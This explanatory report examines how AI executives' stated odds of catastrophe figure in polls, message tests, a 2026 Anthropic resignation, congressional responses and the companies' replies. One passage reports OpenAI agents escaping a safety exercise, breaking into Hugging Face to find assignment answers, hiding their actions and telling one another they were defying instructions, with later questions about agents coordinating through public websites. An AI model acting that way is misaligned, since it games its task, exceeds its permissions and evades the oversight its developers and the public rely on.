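Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of any one could greatly affect the theme's result. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. A better line about extinction, perhaps one from a chief executive, might have scored higher. But the researchers found that messages about jobs and children worked better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus. Reporting that the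 heads of three AI companies all signed the same warning is partly an appeal to consensus.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches after the executives signed the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The statement got more attention than anything else the executives have said about extinction, but it doesn't seem to have led the public to look for more information. People can believe a warning without searching for it, and the researchers accept that search data are a rough guide.

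### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies isolates the effect of a chief executive's stated odds. An experiment could do so with a short text about AI risk that varies only in who is speaking and whether the warning includes a figure, such as 10%. The speaker would be the head of an AI company, a university scientist or a campaigner. Six groups would each read one of the six resulting versions, and a seventh would read nothing about AI.

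Participants would then say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the speaker and AI companies, and whether they support a pause, a ban or safety tests. The researchers would ask the same questions again several weeks later. The texts must be otherwise identical so that the researchers can tell what changed people's answers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people read a packet of "Doomsday" articles. Such a design can test whether one reading session changes opinions, but not which speaker or sentence changed them.

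The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Detecting a difference as large as Berinsky's, 50% against 58%, would take about 600 people per group, or 4,200 across all seven groups. About 60% of the people Berinsky recontacted agreed to take part, so at that rate the researchers would have to start with about 7,000. Finding out whether a figure helps an executive *more* than it helps a scientist would take about twice as many people per group, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. A study of that size would be expensive for a small campaign group, but not much larger than the headline experiments.

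### Worried, but about other things first

Polls give a very different impression from Seismic's test. Two from autumn 2026 suggest that Americans are already alarmed. AP-NORC published one in October, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Our World in Data reports the other, by Quinnipiac, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes an earlier survey that asked Americans whether they agreed with the sentence the executives had signed.

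Other pollsters asked people to compare problems or explain their views. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked people who thought AI was unsafe to explain why in their own words. In June 2025, Seismic asked about 10,000 people in five countries to rank AI against other problems.

| Poll | What people were asked | Answer |
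|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Whether they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Survey on the extinction statement | Whether they agreed with it | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| YouGov, 2023 | Up to three likely causes of human extinction | About 17% AI, 38% climate change, 55% nuclear war |
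| Civiqs, August 2025 | Why AI is unsafe | Mainly false information, misuse and too little control |
| Seismic, June 2025 | How AI ranks among important problems | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
| Seismic, October 2025 | Which messages were most compelling | Existential risk last of six themes |

These results are compatible because people can worry about more than one thing. Suppose everyone in a town rates their worry about losing their job at 9 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 7. If a pollster asks only about extinction, the whole town will say they're concerned, but if the pollster asks them to choose between the two worries, nobody will pick extinction. Seismic's message test forced this kind of choice, so it shows that people found other messages more compelling, not that extinction is the public's smallest worry about AI.

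Which issue people put first often matters more to a campaign than whether they worry about AI, because a voter has only one vote and a member of parliament has limited time. Someone who tells a Quinnipiac pollster that AI might threaten human survival may still write to her representative about her electricity bill.

The autumn polls also came almost a year after Seismic's test, around the time a viral warning put extinction in the news. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI was around 60% in earlier polls. Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't prove that concern has risen, because Quinnipiac asked a different question.

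People may also worry about AI without fearing the same dangers as the executives. Amodei warned the Senate in 2023 about biological weapons, but *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* reports that respondents in Seismic's five-country survey expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. A campaigner who quotes Amodei may first have to explain what he fears.

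### What a listener makes of "10%"

Hearing an executive's odds can lower or raise a person's own estimate of the risk, depending on what they believed before. When researchers asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Many people already give higher odds than 10%, the low end of Amodei's and Musk's ranges.

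Suppose a listener's new estimate is 70% her old one and 30% the executive's (the weights are invented). If the executive says 10%, someone who started at 1% moves up to 3.7%, but someone who started at 15% moves down to 13.5%, and someone who started at 50% moves down to 38%. The Harvard audience began with a median of 50%, so hearing Amodei's highest figure might have reassured them. A warning without a number, such as Altman's "lights out for all of us", doesn't carry this risk of lowering a listener's estimate.

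The same odds can also sound good or bad depending on which outcome the speaker mentions. Musk's "only 20% chance of annihilation" came with an 80% chance of a good outcome, and Amodei's 25% came with a 75% chance of things going really well. When campaigners quote the chance of catastrophe, a company can truthfully reply with the chance of a good outcome. In a famous experiment that Berinsky recounts, Tversky and Kahneman found that people preferred a safe policy when they read about lives saved, and a gamble when they read about lives lost. Berinsky and two colleagues later found this effect only in people who had passed an attention check.

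### Two ways it could backfire

The warning might make people give up. If the head of an AI company says that the technology could kill everyone and that he can't stop alone, a listener may reasonably wonder what she can do. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so that they play down or avoid the message. They base this on research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. They also mention a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They explain the difference by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

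Wider research on frightening messages gives campaigners more hope. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles and found that such messages generally work, especially when they tell people what they can do. Most of that research was about dangers people can avoid by changing their own behaviour. Preventing an AI catastrophe takes political action, and listeners have to believe it might succeed. This evidence suggests that campaigners should put their request for action close to the quotation, as ControlAI learned to do in its briefings.

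The public's distrust of the executives could also make the message less persuasive. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of Americans surveyed by Anthropic trusted AI companies.

An executive whom people distrust can still persuade them, as the criminal in the 1966 experiment did by arguing against his own interests. So a campaigner can call an executive reckless and still ask people to believe his warning without contradiction. But this works only on listeners who think the warning goes against the executive's interests. Those who see it as marketing will discount it, and distrust gives them a reason to see it that way.

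A quotation that persuades people of the danger could also improve the company's reputation. In Petty's scholarship experiment, readers thought better of the writer who gave up his own claim. People who hear Amodei admit the danger may likewise conclude that he is honest and that his company is in safe hands, which would work against campaigners who want governments to stop Anthropic. An experiment should therefore measure trust in the company as well as fear of the technology.

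## What happened when the odds reached a mass audience in September 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views on X, many times the reach of earlier resignations over AI safety. A colleague who still worked there backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. American politicians of both parties responded within two days, and journalists and a senator repeated the odds that Musk and Amodei had given earlier. But the main bills in Congress were already under way, and politicians talked more about AI agents escaping human control than about anyone's estimate of the odds.

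### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

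The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

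Coxon's most alarming claim was that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is a version of the own-words argument in which a witness reports the admission instead of a campaigner quoting it. It also treats an executive's milder public remarks as a sign that he is holding back, which outsiders cannot check.

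By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), had replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He also considered the risk from current models relatively low, and worried that recursive self-improvement would arrive sooner than expected. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* includes this qualification, but his most quoted lines do not.

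Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most that campaigners quote because he named both the event and the period. But he gave only a lower limit, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. The Next Web adds that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. It describes him as an executive speaking "unprompted", which is slightly too strong, since he leads a research team and was answering a colleague. Still, no interviewer had asked him for a number, and no campaigner had publicized his words.

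Other researchers soon agreed. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was about to join the board of the company's nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This was a change of mind for Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe.

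### The executives' older figures return

Journalists looked for other estimates to compare with Hubinger's. On 9 September Axios published an explainer with Musk's figure of around 20% and Amodei's 10% to 25%. It also quoted the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of doom at 99.99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a second article that week, Axios used Amodei's later figure of 25% instead. Amodei did give both figures, but Axios gave the date of his estimate only in the second article.

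An executive's odds also reached daytime television. On 9 September an interviewer on *The View* asked Senator Ted Cruz what Congress would do about AI that researchers say could kill people this decade. Cruz said the question reminded him of his own podcast interview with Musk in March 2025, according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*. That account gives Musk's odds of catastrophe as 20% and omits the "maybe 10%" that Musk had added at the time.

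Campaigners usually quote an executive's odds to get attention, but in September the press went looking for the odds after people were already paying attention. Amodei had given Axios his 25% almost a year earlier, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) acknowledges that he and numerous others had given the outlet similar warnings for years. Amodei's number was higher than Hubinger's minimum and he ran the company, so neither a large figure nor a powerful speaker is enough to make a warning spread. Coxon, whom Axios called a low-level employee, set off the alarm with a post that apparently contained no percentage.

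### Earlier resignations with a smaller audience

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with those of two other researchers who had resigned over safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about 1 million views after 48 hours.

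Coxon's post had 142 million views after about a day and a half, about 140 times as many as Sharma's drew in roughly the same time. Bloomberg later put the count at more than 150 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. The audience was therefore smaller than the view count, though the gap between the three posts is far too large for repeat viewing to explain.

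Lichtenberg describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's, but the lines he quotes are less alike than that. Leike criticised a company's priorities, a complaint that means little to someone who doesn't know what a safety team does. Sharma's "peril" could have meant almost anything. Coxon said that everyone might die, and by when, which a reader can understand without any background.

Three posts are a very small sample, and a post's reach depends heavily on luck. The comparison is still useful for testing explanations, because a good explanation should fit Leike and Sharma as well as Coxon.

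### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Polling and tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all showed the change in February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. By September, at least 71% of respondents in both Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls opposed building a data centre near them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% were worried about higher electricity bills. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, then moved to restrict it over the summer.

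Opposition to data centres explains the politicians' response better than it explains the views. Voters angry about their electricity bills have a reason to welcome an insider's attack on AI companies, which gives their senators a reason to take notice. That opposition may have helped Coxon, but if it alone determined views, Sharma's post would have drawn more than Leike's. Hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres when Leike resigned, and opinion was turning against them when Sharma did, yet Leike's post drew about six times as many views.

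An availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, is a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Lichtenberg notes that a true claim can start a cascade as easily as a false one, and that something as trivial as a post's timing can set it off. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. The theory explains the size of the gap between their audiences well, since small early advantages grow quickly. It is much less useful for explaining why Coxon's post spread more widely than Sharma's, because it would fit the opposite outcome equally well.

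Coxon also appeared to have given up money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This made his warning seem to go against his financial interest, so he could answer the charge of doom marketing better than an executive could. The answer isn't complete, because he still owned shares in OpenAI, which might also rise in value if investors came to think AI was more powerful. But he had also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote it.

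The shares can't explain most of the post's reach, because most of the views came before the news about them was widely known. Axios presented that news as a scoop in an article reporting that the post already had more than 115 million views, over three-quarters of the 150 million that Bloomberg later counted. The sacrifice may have made later readers more inclined to believe Coxon.

Anthropic's planned share sale gave the press another reason to cover the story. The company expected to start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, and Axios thought the sale might value it at $2 trillion. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, and even those with no opinion on superintelligence could argue about his motives. No source shows that this dispute brought many readers to Coxon's post. The sale mattered more afterwards, when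 officials could threaten it.

The agreement of other insiders is a stronger explanation. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. The writer Cal Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. A company can't dismiss the person it employs to work on the problem as disgruntled or ill-informed as easily as it can someone who has left. Fortune (2026) adds that most earlier criticism of this kind had targeted OpenAI, while Anthropic was known as the cautious company.

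Agreement among insiders wasn't enough by itself to alarm Congress this much. The July letter from AI company employees caused no comparable alarm, even though its signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. But that letter asked for a policy in careful language, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about everyone's death. The 2023 statement mentioned extinction but gave no timeframe.

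The public had also just seen AI systems misbehave. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their actions and told one another that they were breaking their instructions. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer". On the day of the resignation, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

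Neither Leike nor Sharma could point to anything like the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in fits the comparison better than data centres do. The post most likely spread because it gave a blunt warning with a deadline, a serving expert confirmed it, and recent incidents made it easier to believe. Resharing then multiplied the effect. This is only a judgement without hourly view counts, which would show whether the post spread faster after Hubinger replied.

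### What politicians did next

Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the political reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff. Democrats led the reaction and fewer Republicans joined, but it included members of Congress who had seldom taken a strong line on AI. They were responding to Coxon, though the statements reporters quoted seldom included a percentage, with the exception of Cruz, who recalled Musk's figure of 20%.

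| Date in 2026 | Step | Connection with the warnings or odds |
|---|---|---|
| August | Sanders asks three chief executives to pause | Came before Coxon's post; cites their promises to stop |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Came before Coxon's post; cites rogue agents and company promises |
| 9 September | Cruz promotes a bill on catastrophic risks | Cruz cites Musk's odds, but work on the bill began by July |
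| 9–10 September | Hawley and Blumenthal write to OpenAI | Their questions are about rogue agents |
| About 10 September | David Sacks calls for a halt to Anthropic's share sale | Cites Coxon's claims, without odds |
| About 10 September | Calls in Britain for a treaty and a ban | Followed Coxon's post; no reported mention of odds |
| 16 September | Private Senate briefing | Sanders cites a recent incident and "extraordinary dangers" |
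| 18 September | California speeds up independent oversight of AI | No reported connection |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill | AI company employees endorse it with warnings of their own |

Cruz is one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China at AI, so his alarm was more surprising than most. He called the risk "scary as hell", and on *The View* he said he was working on legislation with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", and Cruz had known Musk's odds for eighteen months. The odds helped Cruz explain the bill to a television audience, but there is no sign that they led him to write it.

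Other members of Congress responded by promoting ideas they already had. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bill for oversight of advanced models. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". His phrase comes closest to the companies' own warnings about death, but he gave no odds.

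Congress had other concerns about AI. In their letters, Senator Hawley asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Senator Blumenthal asked Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says autonomous cyberattacks drew Congress's attention to AI that autumn. That explanation fits the letters better than the quoted odds do, since a break-in, unlike a probability, is something a senator can investigate by demanding records.

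Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's share sale must wait until somebody could investigate the claims made by Coxon, the whistleblower, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The shares still began trading on 19 November. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. ControlAI had been lobbying British politicians since 2024, so Coxon's post gave new publicity to a cause that already had supporters in Parliament.

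### Sanders's ban and the employees who backed it

Sanders had been using executives' words for months before Coxon resigned. In April he told a panel of scientists that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement, and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. The panellists agreed that Hinton's odds of 10% to 20% were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*.

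By August, Sanders was relying on AI executives' earlier statements that their companies would stop or pause if AI became too hard to control. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* reports that he reminded Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg of those statements in a letter. Common Dreams quotes him urging them in the letter to "Stand by your word."

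He made the same argument when he announced the ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they couldn't operate their technology safely. It also quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause, and accuses all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep their word. The release contains no percentages. Promises are easier to turn into a bill than odds are, because a legislator can propose to make a company keep its promise, but has to explain why a particular probability justifies a particular law.

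Axios' *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026) broke the news of the Senate briefing on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Senators were to spend an hour on 16 September hearing from Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that no AI company had a speaker. At the Senate's AI forums in 2023, technology executives had told senators what rules they could accept. Cotra's inclusion let senators ask about events that had already happened as well as about Hinton's odds.

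Tegmark saw the briefing as a breakthrough and thought Washington was finally taking the danger seriously, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). He wanted an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. He has campaigned on the issue for years, so he had an incentive to announce success. But Sanders and Steve Bannon had both taken part in a conference on AI that week, which independently supports part of what he said.

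Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

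Cerón Uribe and Scholz backed a particular bill as well as warning of the danger, so campaigners can quote them in support of a ban without stretching their words. The chief executives never gave campaigners that kind of support, and anyone quoting the 2023 signatories in favor of a ban has to supply the rest of the argument. However, Cerón Uribe and Scholz have far less authority than the head of a company.

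The bill was still unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The warnings also didn't feature much in advertising for November's midterm elections, judging by Bellingcat's study of the AI-funded campaigns, which often didn't mention AI at all. Coxon, previously a witness, joined the protest outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading.

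## How did the companies and their defenders respond?

The executives whom campaigners quote most often did not retract their warnings. Dario Amodei repeated his and called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed with him in September 2026, though their companies kept developing more powerful AI. The sharpest attacks on the warnings came from people who want AI to advance quickly. One of them, a Republican senator, quoted Amodei's 25% odds of catastrophe back at him as proof of alarmism.

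| Response | Example | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by the warning | Amodei, throughout 2026 | The suspicion that he doesn't mean it | Why he may expose everyone to the risk |
| Promise to slow down together | Amodei and Altman, September 2026 | The charge of inconsistency, in part | Who enforces the promise |
| Advertise the questions | Anthropic, July 2026 | The complaint that companies ignore people's fears | Who decides when to stop |
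| Say nothing | The hunger strikers' letters | Nothing | All the campaigners' arguments |
| Change the remedy | Altman in the Senate, 2025 | The call for strict limits | The risk itself |
| Attack the warning | Jensen Huang, David Sacks, a Pentagon official | The executives' value as witnesses | Warnings from people outside the companies |
| Tell the executive to stop alarming people | Senator Bernie Moreno, October 2026 | The inconsistency, by changing the words | Whether the warning is true |

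### Amodei stands by his warnings

Amodei has tried to distance himself from prophecies of doom without withdrawing what he said. In a January 2026 essay, described by SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he thought the newer focus only on AI's opportunities was also a mistake, because the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

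Amodei's best-known reply to the charge of doom marketing came in June and was about jobs. In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Emily Chang asked him about his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and told him some people called such talk marketing that benefits Anthropic. "The idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing," he replied. He said he discussed remedies such as tax policy in every interview, but people on social media saw only three-second clips.

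The same defence could cover his warnings about catastrophe, since he proposes remedies for that too. But it is a weak defence, because plenty of marketing pairs a danger with a remedy, as burglar alarm adverts do. Amodei's complaint about short clips is stronger, and coverage of his reply soon provided another example. He had told Chang that his message was "definitely not doom is coming", meaning that he wasn't predicting doom. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) changed this to "no doom is coming", which sounds like a promise that all will be well.

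In August Amodei answered the opposite complaint, that he had frightened the public too much. The investor Gavin Baker had argued on the *All-In* podcast that hostility to AI was hurting the companies and endangering American leadership, and had asked Amodei to sound more positive. Amodei replied in a long post on X, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He blamed the hostility on "a crisis of trust" rather than on anyone's warnings. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on "our big promises to benefit the world". He said the way to win people back was "actually curing cancer" (Semafor, 2026, *Amodei addresses AI backlash*).

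When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Paddo concluded that their disagreement "was never about the facts". That is roughly right about the danger, but they did disagree about whether a careful person should stay in the AI race.

Amodei went further on 13 September and accused his own industry of concealing the truth, which went beyond the admissions campaigners had spent years quoting. "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, he told CBS News, which used the line as the headline of its interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

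When asked, in effect, why he builds a technology he fears, Amodei has talked about his father, who died of an illness in 2006. Fortune (2025) reports that the illness's cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. Amodei said the loss taught him how urgent such problems are, and he sees AI as the only way to solve problems in biology that are "beyond human scale". He thinks he appreciates AI's benefits better than self-described optimists do. This is a serious reply to the argument that the risk is intolerable, but it doesn't address the demand for consent.

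The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest defence of the executives' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He traces Amodei's worry to October 2013, almost four years before the remark campaigners quote. Amodei had no job in technology then, and the record of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about strategy on the risks of superintelligence fills 62 pages. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

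Alexander also points to people with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

These facts make it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell software. They also make the executives' statements less important to campaigners, who can cite the survey instead. And a belief that Amodei held sincerely in 2013 doesn't settle whether he was right to found an AI company in 2021.

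### Promises to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators monitor every leading lab, that AI companies in all democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States and China coordinate their development of new models. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, promising "employee-like access" to evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents.

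Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Reece (2026) quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier* and was struck by it because the two men agree on so little. Elon Musk also responded favourably. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) includes Google's AI lab, which it calls "GoogleMind", among those who joined in, and disapproves of them all.

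This was a better answer to the charge of inconsistency than anything Amodei had said about his motives, because it was an action. Anthropic has long justified competing at the front as part of a "race to the top", in which one company's precautions push its rivals to match them. Amodei defended the idea again in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and cited his own June essay in favour of binding rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, companies have to restrain one another in the meantime.

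OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, a very good example of the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. But companies can also weaken their promises, as Anthropic did only seven months earlier when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators would achieve much. He grants that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks this concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government makes them. He argues that an evaluator based at Anthropic would work beside people earning far more (he has seen entry-level jobs there advertised at around $400,000) and would eventually apply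 to join them. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

Karpf's objection is strong because a company that invites its inspectors can also send them away. It applies less to the second part of Amodei's plan if governments turn the common rules into law. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticises Amodei for not going far enough and notes that he acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

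Altman's agreement with Amodei was another shift in his position on regulation. In May 2023 he had asked the Senate for a licence system covering the most powerful models. When he testified again in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, so his answer isn't an exact reversal, but a licence is a form of prior approval and he didn't defend one. He hadn't changed his mind about the danger, and five months later he still called superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind. Campaigners who quote only his warnings miss that he had changed his remedy.

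OpenAI had already slowed down a little before Amodei's essay. It paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July. In an August letter, Sanders reminded the company of its promise to "halt further development" if its AI ever reached a "critical" threshold without strong safeguards, and wrote, "That moment is here." OpenAI partly agreed. Kahn reports that in the same month it classed its unreleased Astra model as a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added closer monitoring and tighter barriers to the internet.

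OpenAI said it paused some training for a fortnight because of the break-in and Astra's abilities, so campaigners can't claim credit for the pause. On 3 September, Sanders complained that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to keep their word. The pause makes that complaint look too harsh, though it is much less than the campaigners want.

### Anthropic's "hard questions"

Anthropic adopted the campaigners' questions in a television advertisement in July 2026. The company showed it during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, so it reached people who had never heard of p(doom). Viewers saw a burning house, then an algorithm scanning the faces in a crowd, and then a cemetery, as a voice asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?"

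Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, notes that Anthropic's film was meant to reassure despite its grim images. Its tagline was "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said in an announcement that people had many such questions and "It's our job to address them." Altman wrote that he had thought the film was satire. Another critic mocked the idea that showing gravestones for half a second could raise the question of stopping a dangerous superintelligence.

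The film deserves some credit. A company that wanted to hide the danger would not pay to put a graveyard on television, and viewers with fears about AI learned that the companies building it take those fears seriously. But the film doesn't answer the question about the brakes, which Stop the AI Race had been asking outside Anthropic's office since March. Anthropic's statement that addressing such questions is "our job" may even make the consent problem worse, because campaigners object that a private company has taken this decision upon itself, and Anthropic replied that it could be trusted with it.

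The advertisement also fits poorly with Amodei's interview a month earlier. He was right that a warning isn't necessarily marketing, but the company had bought airtime for this warning.

### Letters without a reply

Amodei is not known to have publicly answered the letter that Guido Reichstadter left for him in September 2025, although Reichstadter fasted outside Amodei's office for 30 days. Reporters had also recorded no answer to Elliot Callender by 2 December 2026.

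A company can defend this silence on the grounds that if its chief executive meets one hunger striker, others may starve themselves to get a meeting, and some could die. Lawyers also restrict what a company says while it is selling shares, which might explain Anthropic's caution with Callender, who began his fast four days after trading opened. But that can't be the whole explanation, because two days into the fast Amodei publicly disputed a news story about his views on AI and free will.

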